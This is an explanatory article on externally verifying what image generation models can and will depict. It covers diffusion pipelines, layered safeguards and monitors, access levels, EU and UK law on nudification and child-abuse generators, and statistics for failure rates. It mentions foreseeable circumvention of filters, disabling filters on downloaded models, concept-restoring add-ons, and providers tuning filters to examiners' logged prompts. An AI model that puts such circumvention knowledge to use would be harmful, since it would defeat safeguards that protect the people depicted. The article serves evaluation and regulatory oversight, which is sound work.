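# External verification of what image generation models will and will not depict

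## How image generators work and what an outside examiner can reach

External verification of an image generator means establishing, from outside the company that built it, which kinds of picture it can produce and which it withholds. The examiner may be a regulator, an auditor or an academic researcher. Examiners look for a concept, meaning any visual content that people can recognise and name, such as an object, a particular person's face, a painter's style or an act.

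If a company says its system will not depict X, an examiner might ask for X in twenty different wordings and never get a picture of it. The company may be right, but the examiner could get the same result if the model can draw X but a filter blocks it, if the model draws X only once in five hundred attempts, or if it needs a wording the examiner didn't try. Some laws now forbid generators of certain pictures, so it matters which explanation is true. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how a model makes a picture and what stands between the model and the user.

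### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion, DALL·E 3 and Midjourney all rely on diffusion models, as Yuan, Ma and colleagues note in *What Lurks Within?* (2025). A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, guided by a text prompt. Training runs the other way, and it is the easier half to understand. Engineers take a photograph, add a known amount of noise, and train a neural network to estimate what they added. Maleki and Pourmoazemi (2025), in *Diffusion Models*, a mathematical tutorial, write the noisy picture as

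$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $x_0$ is the clean image, $\epsilon$ is pure noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the step counter $t$ goes up. The formula is a mixing recipe. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.9$ the image enters with weight 0.95 and the noise with weight 0.32, and most people could still make out the photograph. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.01$ the weights are 0.10 and 0.995, and there is almost nothing left to make out. Training minimises the squared difference between the noise that went in and the network's estimate of it.

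When a user enters a harmless prompt such as "a cook slicing beetroot", a text encoder, itself a neural network, turns the words into a list of vectors. The text-to-image model *Lens* (2026) uses a language model with 20 billion parameters as its encoder. The system then generates a grid of random noise. The main network estimates the noise in the grid, and the system subtracts part of that estimate. These two steps repeat anywhere from a few times to a thousand. On each pass, the network scores how relevant each piece of the prompt is to each patch of the picture, and mixes information from the prompt into each patch according to those scores. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues built this mechanism, called cross-attention, into diffusion models in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021).

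Left alone, the network follows the prompt rather loosely. The usual remedy comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they blank out the prompt on a random share of examples, so that one network learns to denoise both with and without a prompt. At each step of generation the system runs the network both ways and combines the two noise estimates:

$$e = e_{\text{blank}} + \lambda\,(e_{\text{prompt}} - e_{\text{blank}})$$

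$e_{\text{prompt}}$ is the estimate with the prompt, $e_{\text{blank}}$ is the estimate without it, and $e$ is the estimate the system uses. The bracketed term is the difference the prompt makes. The prompt has no effect at $\lambda = 0$, its ordinary effect at $\lambda = 1$, and an exaggerated effect above 1. (Ho and Salimans write the same formula with $w = \lambda - 1$.) Stronger guidance produces images that fit the prompt better and vary less. This matters to an examiner because an operator can make some renderings of a concept rarer or more common by changing $\lambda$, without changing the model's parameters.

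The last component is the decoder. Rombach and colleagues run the denoising on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, because denoising full-size images takes a lot of computation. With a compression factor of 8, a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid. The decoder expands the denoised grid into pixels in one pass.

Newer models keep this pipeline with some changes. In Qwen-Image, which *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) examines, the network predicts a flow (the direction in which the noisy latent should move) instead of the noise. Lens adds a "Reasoner" that rewrites vague requests into detailed prompts before generation starts, so an outside examiner may not know what prompt the image model received.

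Some multimodal language models generate images themselves. DALL·E 3 belonged to a separate series of image models, but with GPT-4o, OpenAI built image generation into the chat model (*Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card*, 2025). *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) classifies Chameleon and Janus as models that turn images into tokens and predict them one after another, much as a language model predicts words. Transfusion and BAGEL run diffusion inside the same transformer that handles text, while OmniGen2 passes the language model's internal states to a separate diffusion network. *Omni-Diffusion-Distill* (2026) describes another group, which hides image and text tokens drawn from one shared vocabulary and fills them in over several rounds. A test that depends on noise estimates does not work on a model that generates images token by token. Where one network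 both interprets the request and draws the picture, it is also harder to separate the refusal of a request from the process of drawing.

### The layers of a deployed system

Customers of a commercial service reach the model only through safeguards, meaning any part of the system that exists to stop an output. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* lists ChatGPT's own refusals and the classifiers that screen prompts as separate safeguards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a more elaborate arrangement, in which a language model checks the request before the image model receives it. A second model, the monitor, inspects all text and images on their way in and the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI also reviews conversations afterwards for signs of biological misuse and suspends some accounts.

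Developers can also train the model itself to refuse. OpenAI trained the "thinking" mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 to turn a forbidden request into a permissible picture. A full system can therefore have a prompt filter, a trained refusal, the image model, an image filter and account rules.

If an examiner sends the beetroot request and gets no image back, the missing image alone doesn't show why. The prompt filter may have reacted to a blade near a person, or the language model may have learned to decline anything with knives in it. The image model may never have learned what a beetroot looks like and produced a lump of raw flesh, which the image filter withheld. Or it may have produced an excellent beetroot, but the filter classified the juice on the cook's hands as blood. The account may also belong to a child, and the operator may have restricted it.

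Real error messages can be just as unhelpful. *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a request for six images through the company's programming interface, with moderation set to low, that returned only a generic notice that the safety system had rejected it. The user says that ChatGPT always succeeds, and that other requests through the interface return fewer images than requested, without explanation. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem is, but an examiner who counts images should also count the missing ones and record which route each request took.

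OpenAI's own tests give some view of what happens when a user gets no image. For its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the company wrote prompts meant to produce forbidden images, collected 3,112 images, and had an automated grader judge each one by the consensus of ten verdicts. The grader found that 685 of them, or 22.0%, broke the rules. By OpenAI's measurements, the prompt layer of its safeguards would have caught 529 of the 685, the image layer 598, and at least one of the two 658, leaving 27 that neither would have caught.

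Write $m$ for the share of images in which the model depicts forbidden content and $b$ for the share of those that the safeguards block. The share that reaches the user is

$$r = m\,(1-b)$$

which here comes to 0.220 × 0.039, or about 0.9%. In thinking mode the grader flagged 464 of 6,944 images and the safeguards missed 58 of those, so $r$ is 0.067 × 0.125, or about 0.8%. The two modes look almost identical from outside, though the model in one of them produces forbidden pictures three times as often. An examiner who can only send prompts can estimate $r$, but cannot split it into $m$ and $b$. Counting blocked requests doesn't solve this, since some blocks stop pictures that would have been harmless. (The figures are OpenAI's, on OpenAI's prompts, and the company warns that they do not reflect ordinary use.)

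### Levels of access

Researchers usually sort access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, but they disagree on what grey-box means. In *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), grey-box access adds a little information to each output, such as its probability. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) extends the term to internal activations and fine-tuning (further training on the evaluator's own data). *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to the logs and system prompts of a deployed product, with no view of the model's internals. Two auditors could both report grey-box access after working with quite different information and tools, so it is safer to specify what each one had.

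| Access | What the examiner gets | What the examiner can observe | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | The product or its programming interface | Images, refusals and how often each occurs | Which layer acted; what the bare model would have drawn |
| Prompts with safeguards off | The same model without filters and, ideally, without refusal training | What the model draws when nothing intervenes | The model's internals; concepts that no tested prompt brought out |
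| Weights | The model's parameters, to run on the examiner's own machines | Internal activations; the effects of fine-tuning; as many samples as the budget allows | The product's filters and account rules; what the model learned from |
| Training data | The images and captions | Whether X was among them, and how often | Whether the model learned to depict X |

A test described as "safeguards off" may not remove every safeguard. An operator can switch off a filter in a moment, but a trained refusal is part of the model's parameters, so removing it takes a different version of the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists such "helpful-only" models among the things evaluators may need. If an examiner tests with the filters off but the refusal training still in place, and X never appears, the examiner cannot tell whether that training is the cause.

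Access to a model's weights allows the closest inspection, including with tools such as sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the model's activations in terms of a learned dictionary. But an examiner learns little about the product this way, because its filters are separate software. Yuan and colleagues point out that users who download a model can easily disable its filters. Users can also add concepts with small add-ons. A common kind for Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes up about 25 megabytes, compared with roughly 5 gigabytes for the full model. A verdict on the original model therefore does not carry over to the versions that people share.

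Most examiners get much less than this. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that outside access to leading AI systems is often limited to prompting and depends on the developer's goodwill, and that evaluators rarely if ever receive model internals or training data. This is a serious handicap because prompting is unreliable for finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that only a particular input sets off, according to *Expanding External Access*. Developers might be more willing to grant a smaller request, such as a log showing which layer stopped each test prompt. That would narrow down the beetroot question a great deal without revealing any of the model's parameters.

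Training data is the hardest to obtain. The collections are large and often uncurated, as Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues observe in *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024), so even a company willing to share its data may not know what it contains. Companies also treat their data as a competitive asset, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes them as becoming more restrictive about it. Privacy is another obstacle. OpenAI, for example, trains its image models partly on information from users and business partners, and tries to filter out personal details. Datasets can also contain illegal material. Abdel Magid and colleagues found child sexual abuse material in a dataset of prompts and human preferences that other researchers had used to train an evaluation metric. A company that handed over an unscreened collection might be distributing such material, and the examiner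 receiving it.

Even a complete record of the training data would not establish what a model can depict. The model may fail to learn something that appeared only a few times, and if it has learned horses and glass, it can probably draw a glass horse without having processed a picture of one.

### Four claims that sound alike

"Our system will not depict X" might mean that the underlying model *cannot* depict X. Since nobody can try every input, the claim is that no input found within a stated budget of effort makes the model produce a picture of X. A company might make a model unable to depict X by keeping X out of the training data, or by concept removal, which alters a trained model so that it no longer depicts a chosen concept. One recognisable picture refutes the claim, provided that people agree on what counts as recognisable. Yuan and colleagues use a workable standard, under which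 a concept is present if the model can generate outputs that match a small set of reference examples.

More often the company means that the system *refuses* to return a depiction of X that the model could produce. Getting no image back is evidence only that the system does not return X, not that the model could depict it. The 685 forbidden images in OpenAI's test establish that ability for ChatGPT Images 2.0, and an outsider could not have produced that number. Refusal also lasts only as long as the safeguard does. If an operator loosens a filter for some customers, they can get the images, which would not happen if the model had never been able to draw them.

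A system that *seldom* depicts X does so at a low rate, which has to be measured over a set of prompts. Abdel Magid and colleagues compute the rate by generating $K$ images for each of $N$ prompts, running an object detector over the results, and dividing the number of images that contain the concept by $N \times K$. When they asked for pictures of people in various professions, women appeared in 28.4% of images under one earlier study's set-up and in 19.6% under another's. Concepts can also appear when the prompt doesn't mention them. Nearly every image for "a person with a disability" contained a wheelchair. So "seldom" means little until the company specifies the prompts. Even at a rate of one in a thousand, a service that makes a million images a day would produce a thousand images of X daily.

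The weakest claim is that nobody *has seen* the system depict X. This claim describes only the tests that have been run, so it is trivially true of a system that nobody has tested. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT Images 2.5 showed users forbidden extremist content in 0.00% of cases. The company does not give the number of prompts in that category, but the older model's 2.56% fits one picture out of 39, and the other percentages in the row also fit a total of 39. About six of those prompts ended in a block, so the safeguards partly explain the zero. Luck may also have contributed. If each prompt had an independent 1% chance of getting a forbidden picture through to the user, a test of 39 prompts would still show none about two-thirds of the time.

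## What the law asks an examiner to show, and what it lets them test

Whether a clean result on 39 prompts is good enough depends partly on what the company has to prove. This became a practical matter in the European Union on 2 December 2026, when a ban on certain image generators began to apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, added the ban to Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

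The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, left the ban out of its proposal of November 2025. The Council, where the national governments sit, added it to its negotiating position in March 2026, and the Parliament adopted a similar position, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. By then users of the social network X had used its chatbot, Grok, to make and share large numbers of sexualised pictures of women and girls, as Seck and Maier (2026) describe in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*.

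### What the ban covers

Point (ba) of Article 5(1) covers systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. Point (bb) covers systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material. Much of the detail is in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs that explain an EU law before its articles begin. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but recitals create no obligations of their own.

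To show that a picture falls under point (ba), an examiner has to establish several facts, including that the person in it is identifiable. Soares (2026), in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*, reports that "identifiable" has the same meaning as in EU data protection law, so a face, a name, a location or another distinguishing characteristic can be enough. A nude picture of an invented adult is outside the ban. A system might produce such pictures freely and still refuse to undress a real person, so testing it only with invented people provides little evidence of whether it will produce pictures that fall under point (ba).

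The picture must also be realistic, which rules out cartoons. Under recital 12, realism depends on whether the face, voice or body is credible, whatever the setting, so a convincing body on the surface of Mars counts. Recital 12 also lists the body parts that count as intimate and excludes partly nude pictures that do not reveal them. The fake pictures of Italy's prime minister in lingerie, which Soares says revived the debate this year, would therefore probably be lawful under the AI Act. An examiner who counts violations with a detector that flags underwear will count too many.

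An examiner needs the original as well as the altered picture, because the ban counts any change that exposes more of the body as "manipulation", but not a change to the background or brightness of an existing intimate picture.

Consent is harder to test, because it isn't visible in the picture. Recital 12 mentions shops' try-on apps, which redraw a customer's photograph in different clothes, as lawful if they expose no intimate parts or if the person in the picture has consented to the exposure. To test such an app without making a picture that anyone objects to, an examiner could recruit an adult volunteer, get written consent, and upload the volunteer's photograph. If the app returns a picture that exposes the volunteer and never asks for proof of consent, it would presumably do the same with a stranger's photograph.

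Where a company does intend its system to make intimate pictures, recital 12 calls for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. An examiner can check whether the system accepts a false declaration of consent. Silvia Semenzin, a researcher on digital violence whom Soares interviewed, wants whoever creates or shares an image to have to prove consent, so that victims do not have to prove they didn't consent after the image has spread.

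### What a general image tool has to get wrong

A company does not break the law merely by building a model that can generate the banned material. The European Parliament and Council write in recital 12 that the ban should not stop providers from developing that technical ability. An official at Luxembourg's data protection authority told Soares that the measure is "not a strict prohibition" and concerns purpose and use.

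*AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a briefing by the Irish law firm William Fry, explains that under Article 5(1a) a provider may not sell or launch a system whose intended purpose is to make the forbidden material. If an app's advertisements promise to undress people in photographs, they may be better evidence of its purpose than even a large set of test images.

Most image generators have other purposes, and for them the test has two parts, both of which must be met. The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or features must make the forbidden material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. The system must also lack reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent that outcome and correct observed or reported misuse. An examiner has to decide how to test nearly every phrase of this.

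The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" determines which prompts belong in the test. Recital 12 includes foreseeable misuse and foreseeable attempts to get around the safeguards, so a set of only polite, direct requests is too narrow. The examiner can justify a wider set by drawing on complaints, press reports and workarounds that users already share. A provider may object that a request was too strange to foresee, but that objection is weaker once somebody has reported it. Choosing the prompts before running the test is sensible, because adding prompts until something fails shows only that a sufficiently determined person can make the system fail.

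"Reproducible" is about whether a result comes back. Imagine two systems that each return a forbidden picture in 1% of attempts. With system A, one wording in a hundred works every time and the other ninety-nine never work. With system B, every wording works once in a hundred attempts. Anyone who learns the right wording for A can produce the picture at will, and wordings spread quickly. A user of B has to keep trying. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $r$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

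$$1-(1-r)^n$$

which is about 63% for $r = 0.01$ and $n = 100$. System A clearly produces a reproducible outcome. For B the answer depends on whether a hundred attempts is a lot, and on a service with no limit on free attempts it may take a user one evening. To distinguish A from B, the examiner has to repeat each wording many times as well as try many wordings.

"Without significant technical modification" limits what the examiner may do to the system. Rewording a prompt surely doesn't modify the system, and retraining the model on thousands of new pictures probably modifies it significantly. It is less clear whether disabling a downloaded model's filter, or loading a small add-on that supplies a concept, counts as significant. If disabling the filter is a minor change, the publisher of a downloadable model cannot rely on that filter and would have to change the model itself or its training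 data. If loading an add-on is also minor, even those changes may not be enough, because the add-on restores what the publisher removed.

For the duty to correct misuse, Recital 12 takes into account how the provider releases the system, and gives open-source releases as an example. A provider cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The recital does not list which modifications count as significant, so an examiner who had to modify a system should record exactly what they changed, how long it took, and what equipment and skill it needed. A regulator or court can then decide whether the change was significant.

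### How reliable is "reliably"?

The safeguards must "reliably prevent" the outcome, but neither the recitals nor William Fry's account of Article 5(1a) gives a failure rate. Recital 12 allows for some failures, since it treats safeguards as adequate if they align with the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden material. Safeguards must meet both conditions, so a company whose filter is as good as anyone's still falls short if the whole industry's filters are poor. A company that has greatly reduced the likelihood may also fall short if its rivals have adopted better methods, which means an unchanged system could pass one year and fail the next.

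Suppose a regulator finds that a service returns forbidden pictures in 0.9% of attempts, the rate implied by OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT Images 2.0 across all its categories of forbidden content. The text of the law doesn't settle whether that rate is low enough. It would look respectable if competitors were at 5% but careless if they were at 0.05%. For child abuse material, a regulator might find it intolerable whatever the competitors' rates.

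The two parts of the provider's test correspond only roughly to the two factors in $r = m(1-b)$, where $m$ is how often the model depicts forbidden content and $1-b$ is how often the safeguards fail to block it. Recital 12 lists data cleaning and refusal training among the safeguards, but both work inside the model and lower $m$, whereas a filter raises $b$.

This makes the legal question easier for an examiner who can only send prompts. A high $r$ on foreseeable prompts is evidence on both parts of the question: that the outcome can occur, and that the safeguards did not stop it. A low $r$ favours the company whether the model cannot depict the concept or the system refuses to return it. The difference still matters because users may get around a refusal, and under recital 12, providers should take foreseeable circumvention into account.

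An examiner can test the duty to correct misuse by reporting a failure, waiting, and then repeating the original prompt along with several close variants. If only the variants still produce the picture, the company has blocked one prompt without fixing the underlying problem. For providers that keep control of their system, for instance through a website, recital 12 suggests methods for tracking and reporting misuse. An examiner could ask to see the records, including how many days passed between a report and a fix.

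The word "demonstrably" puts much of this work on the provider. William Fry advises companies to be able to produce a documented assessment of whether forbidden output is foreseeable and reproducible, evidence of their safeguards and testing, and a process for acting on reports. The firm also thinks a provider relying only on its terms of use would struggle to show that its safeguards are adequate. An outside examiner would naturally start with the company's own test records. A percentage given without the number of prompts tested, like OpenAI's 0.00% for extremist content, would be weak evidence.

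The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced draft guidelines on how the bans apply, open for comment until 8 January 2027. They will complement the February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, which predate the ban on these generators. The Commission describes those earlier guidelines as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. Even if the final new guidelines included an acceptable failure rate, a court could disagree with it. For now, an examiner would do better to report the failure rate, the prompts and the effort than to announce a pass or a fail.

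### Who enforces the ban

National authorities share enforcement with the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The AI Office is solely responsible when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. It also supervises systems that are very large online platforms or search engines, or are embedded in one. An image generator inside a large AI company's chatbot would normally fall under the AI Office, as would Grok inside X. A small undressing app built on another company's downloadable model would fall under a national authority.

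A national authority can ask the AI Office to act against a system the Office supervises. The European Parliament and Council give the Office four months to reply that it intends to use its powers or to explain why not. Soares reported in June 2026 that many national authorities still lacked the legal powers to enforce the ban. Ireland has since designated 15 authorities to supervise the AI Act, according to William Fry.

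The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum only when turnover exceeds €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies. An app maker with a turnover of €2 million would face at most €140,000, which may not deter a business that expects to reopen under another name. But authorities can also withdraw a system from the market. On the day the ban began to apply, the Commission used a different law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about the spread of undressing apps.

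Individuals and organisations can also complain to the authorities or go to court, according to the European Commission. An academic could submit careful test results as a complaint, and an authority could then make demands that the academic has no legal power to make.

### What an authority can demand

The powers to obtain access come from several laws, and the lawmakers did not write all of them with image generators in mind.

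| Legal basis | Who can use it | What they can demand | The difficulty with an image generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission, through the AI Office | Access to a general-purpose model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code | It concerns the model, while the ban concerns the system |
| AI Act, Article 74 | National authorities | Documentation and the data used for training, validation and testing; source code in some cases | These rights cover high-risk systems, and an ordinary image generator is not one |
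| Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, Article 14 | National authorities, and the AI Office for the systems it supervises | Documents and data relevant to compliance, inspections, and samples of a product bought under a cover identity | It has no express right to a whole training set |

Article 92 allows the deepest access to a model. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes draft rules under which access could include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, the ability to inspect and modify the system's state, and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. An examiner with this access could run the model without its filters and look at its internal activations. The Commission could also require the provider to disable logging of the examiners' activity, to the extent that the integrity and confidentiality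 of the evaluation require. Without such a rule, a company could read the test prompts in its logs and adjust its filter to them.

Article 92 applies only to general-purpose models. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a text-to-image model may count as general-purpose if its training took more than about $10^{23}$ computing operations. Large commercial models are likely to exceed that, but smaller ones, which people often adapt for undressing apps, may not.

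An authority that has the power to buy products under a cover identity does not need the company's cooperation to test them. It can open an account like any other customer and test the service that customers get, though this still gives it only prompt access.

Access to training data is the biggest legal difference between an image generator and the systems that Article 74 covers. An authority can demand the data behind software that ranks job applicants, for example, which the AI Act classes as high-risk. No provision gives it the same express right over an ordinary image generator. An authority could argue that training images are "data" relevant to compliance under the 2019 regulation, particularly if the company claims data cleaning as a safeguard. The company could reply that a description of the cleaning is enough. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their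 training content, but readers will rarely be able to tell from it whether the training data included a particular concept.

For systems embedded in a large platform, the AI Act treats the risk assessments and audits required of the platform under the Digital Services Act as the first place to look. Authorities may use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Without that agreement, an official could have a damning document obtained under the Digital Services Act and be unable to use it in an AI Act case.

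### When the test itself is a crime

An examiner normally measures how often a system depicts something by requesting it and counting the results. With child sexual abuse material, making even one image can be a crime, whatever the examiner's reasons. This obstacle is legal, so better access to the system doesn't make testing easier. Some researchers instead test a harmless proxy concept, but they must then argue that their results also apply to the illegal one.

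EU law has an exception, but its reach is uncertain. Point (bb) does not apply "where a 'without right' defence applies under national law". The phrase comes from a directive of 2011 that requires member states to criminalise child abuse material when somebody makes or possesses it "without right", and so leaves room for people with a legitimate reason, such as the police. In recital 13 the Parliament and Council include among the legitimate reasons "red-teaming and evaluation activities" that assess whether a system complies with the ban. (Red-teaming means attacking a system deliberately in order to find its weaknesses.)

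A tester cannot safely rely on recital 13 as permission, because point (bb) refers to defences in national law, and a recital cannot create a defence that a country's criminal code lacks. Recital 15 confirms that the ban does not prevent prosecution under other laws. Recital 13 may help persuade a judge that European legislators regard testing as legitimate, but a university's lawyers will probably want more than that. They would also have to check the law in each country involved, for example if the tester is in France, the server in Ireland and a colleague who grades the results in Poland. Recital 13 does not specify who may test, or how they should store and destroy what they make.

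For intimate pictures of adults, the recitals contain no equivalent exception for testing. Recital 12 forbids professional users to use a system to make such pictures without consent, and an examiner who did so as a test would have made them on purpose. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, which helps developers more than outsiders, who usually meet a system after its release. Examiners can avoid most of the problem by using willing adult volunteers, as in the case of the try-on app, but this does not work for point (bb) because a child cannot consent.

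Britain has chosen to name who may test image models for child abuse imagery. The Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to make an indecent photograph of a child, including a "pseudo-photograph", which looks like a photograph but need not show anything that happened. In the Crime and Policing Bill of 2025, the government proposed a further offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a generator designed for child abuse imagery, with up to five years in prison. A developer who tested a model thoroughly enough to find out whether it could make such images risked committing the offence under the 1978 Act.

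In November 2025 ministers therefore announced an amendment that would let them authorise AI developers and child protection organisations to test models, and gave the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes child abuse imagery, as an example. The government said the tests could also cover protections against extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. The defence applies only if it is in force, regulations set out the conditions, and the tester's own organisation has an authorisation, so a university laboratory without one has no more legal protection than before.

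Britain also has offences covering tools for creating or sharing fake intimate images, in sections 66I to 66L of the Sexual Offences Act 2003. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published on 15 October, gives police non-statutory guidance on them. Enforcement therefore involves the police as well as regulators. A regulator can act on a failure rate that looks too high, but a prosecutor has to prove the elements of an offence beyond reasonable doubt. For that purpose, a developer's messages about what a tool was for may be more useful than a large sample of its output.

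The law in the United States is worse for testers. Federal law treats a computer-generated image as child pornography if it is indistinguishable from a picture of a real minor in sexually explicit conduct, or if someone has made it appear to show an identifiable minor. As of 2025, the statutes had no exception for safety testing. People who possess fewer than three images have a defence if they promptly destroy them or report them to the police. This defence covers only possession, and two images are too few to estimate how often a model produces such material.

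Constitutional law adds more uncertainty. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images of children, ruling that the First Amendment protects private possession at home, but let the charge of producing them stand. Prosecutors appealed. Even if the dismissal is upheld, it would do little to protect testers, who produce images and do so at work.

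The law allows American testers to do more with images of adults. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 criminalizes publishing intimate images, including synthetic ones, without consent, so a researcher who generates an image and deletes it without publishing it has not broken that law. State laws vary.

American researchers have asked for protection, mostly from action by AI companies rather than from criminal prosecution. In March 2024 more than a hundred people signed an open letter asking the companies for a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for testing in good faith. A company can make that promise about its own terms of use, but it cannot waive the criminal law, so a researcher who had the company's full permission could still be prosecuted for what the test produced.

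### Should there be authorised testers?

The best argument for legal permission to test comes from the EU's standard, which requires a provider to show that its safeguards demonstrably prevent child abuse material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. If nobody may lawfully check, the provider can describe its filters and data cleaning but cannot report how often they fail to stop this material. People who want the images will look for weaknesses without permission, so they are likely to find and use them first. Investigators then learn of a weakness from images already in circulation. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, made a similar point about deepfake nudes when the ban began to apply, saying that removing content after the harm is done is "not nearly enough".

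Opponents can reply that each successful test creates the material that the law exists to prevent. That material may resemble a real child, it may leak, and somebody may have to look at it. Automated grading and immediate deletion reduce those risks, but a second examiner cannot check a deleted picture, and a company that disputes the result can question the grader's reliability. Keeping a small encrypted sample with the police might be a reasonable compromise, if the authorisation allows it.

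Another objection is that offenders could call themselves testers. That risk justifies limiting authorisation to named organisations, but not refusing it altogether, because a list is much harder to abuse than a general defence of good intentions. However, if ministers choose the testers, and the testers depend on developers for access, the people best placed to criticise a company may be the least likely to be allowed to test its models. Adding academic groups and regulators to the list would help, as would publishing the reasons for rejecting an applicant.

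The need for this kind of testing depends on how well the alternatives work. If testers could establish what a model will depict by using harmless proxies or inspecting its internals, they would have no reason to create illegal images. A sensible authorisation could require them to try those methods first and to generate illegal material only where the answer remains in doubt and a decision depends on it.

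Permission to test does not oblige developers to have their models tested. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the government's amendment in 2025 but argued that testing should be mandatory for developers. If it stays voluntary, probably only the careful companies will take part, leaving out the makers of undressing apps. To test those apps, an authority would have to use its own powers, such as buying the product under a cover identity, and would need a testing defence that covers its staff.

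## Testing by prompting: samples, error rates and what a clean result proves

An authority that buys an app under a cover identity can send it prompts and examine the images it returns. Most outside tests of image generators consist of this kind of prompting. The examiner decides what counts as a hit, writes prompts, generates several images for each one, judges the images, and divides the hits by the total. Decisions along the way can change the final percentage by a factor of ten.

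Suppose the operator of a drawing service for schools promises that the service will never depict cigarettes. The examiner first has to decide what counts as a cigarette. An unlit one in an ashtray surely does, a vape probably doesn't, and a white stick between somebody's fingers could be chalk. It helps to write the rule down, with borderline examples, before anyone looks at a picture.

A prompt that plainly requests a cigarette tests the rule directly, while a prompt for a Paris café in 1950 tests whether cigarettes appear when the prompt doesn't mention them. The two may well give very different rates, so the examiner should report them separately. Each prompt also needs several images, because every image starts from different random noise, which is determined by a number called the seed. The same café prompt may produce no smokers with one seed and three with another.

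### What the percentage measures

Write $h(x,s,g)=1$ if the service returns a picture with a cigarette for prompt $x$, seed $s$ and settings $g$, and 0 if it returns anything else, including a refusal. The settings cover things like guidance strength, image size and whether the request went through the app or the programming interface. The failure rate is the average

$$p = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;s,\;g}\,[\,h(x,s,g)\,]$$

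where $D$ describes how often each prompt occurs. This is the $r$ of the earlier sections, with the choice of prompts made explicit. An operator who averages over schoolchildren's ordinary requests and an examiner who works from a list of complaints could honestly report figures a hundredfold apart.

With $N$ prompts and $K$ images for each, an examiner can compute not only the image rate (hits divided by $NK$) but also the prompt rate, the share of prompts that gave at least one hit, as *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) does with $K = 10$:

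$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{k}\, b_{ik}$$

Here $b_{ik}$ is 1 if image $k$ for prompt $i$ is a hit, and 0 otherwise.

Reporting both the image rate and the prompt rate is useful because systems with the same image rate can have different prompt rates. In the earlier example, one wording in a hundred always works on system A and the others never do, while every wording works in 1% of attempts on system B. Both have an image rate of 1%. With ten images per prompt, A's prompt rate is still 1%, but B's is $1-0.99^{10}$, or about 9.6%.

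Some tests use only one seed. *InGuard* (2026), for example, generated every image on five models with the seed fixed at 42. This makes the images easy to reproduce, but the resulting rate averages over prompts only, so the test can't show how much the rate might change with a different seed.

### No hits in 3,000 images

Say the examiner generates 3,000 images and finds no cigarette in any of them. If the images are independent draws, the chance of that is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The largest $p$ that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean result is

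$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

which for $n = 3{,}000$ is about 0.1%. (Statisticians call this the rule of three.) So the examiner can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, which still allows 1,000 cigarettes in a million images. To support a claim of less than one in a million, the examiner would need about 3 million images without a hit.

But images from the same prompt are not independent. If a prompt for a sailor on shore leave produces one cigarette, it will probably produce more, and the thirtieth clean picture of a tulip tells the examiner almost nothing that the first didn't. The usual correction shrinks the sample to an effective size

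$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{NK}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between hits on the same prompt. It is 0 when every prompt has the same chance of a hit, as in system B, and 1 when each prompt either always works or never does, as in system A. If the 3,000 images come from 100 prompts with 30 seeds each, and $\rho = 0.5$, then $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 3,000 / 15.5, or about 194. The upper bound rises to about 1.5%, which is 15,000 cigarettes in a million images.

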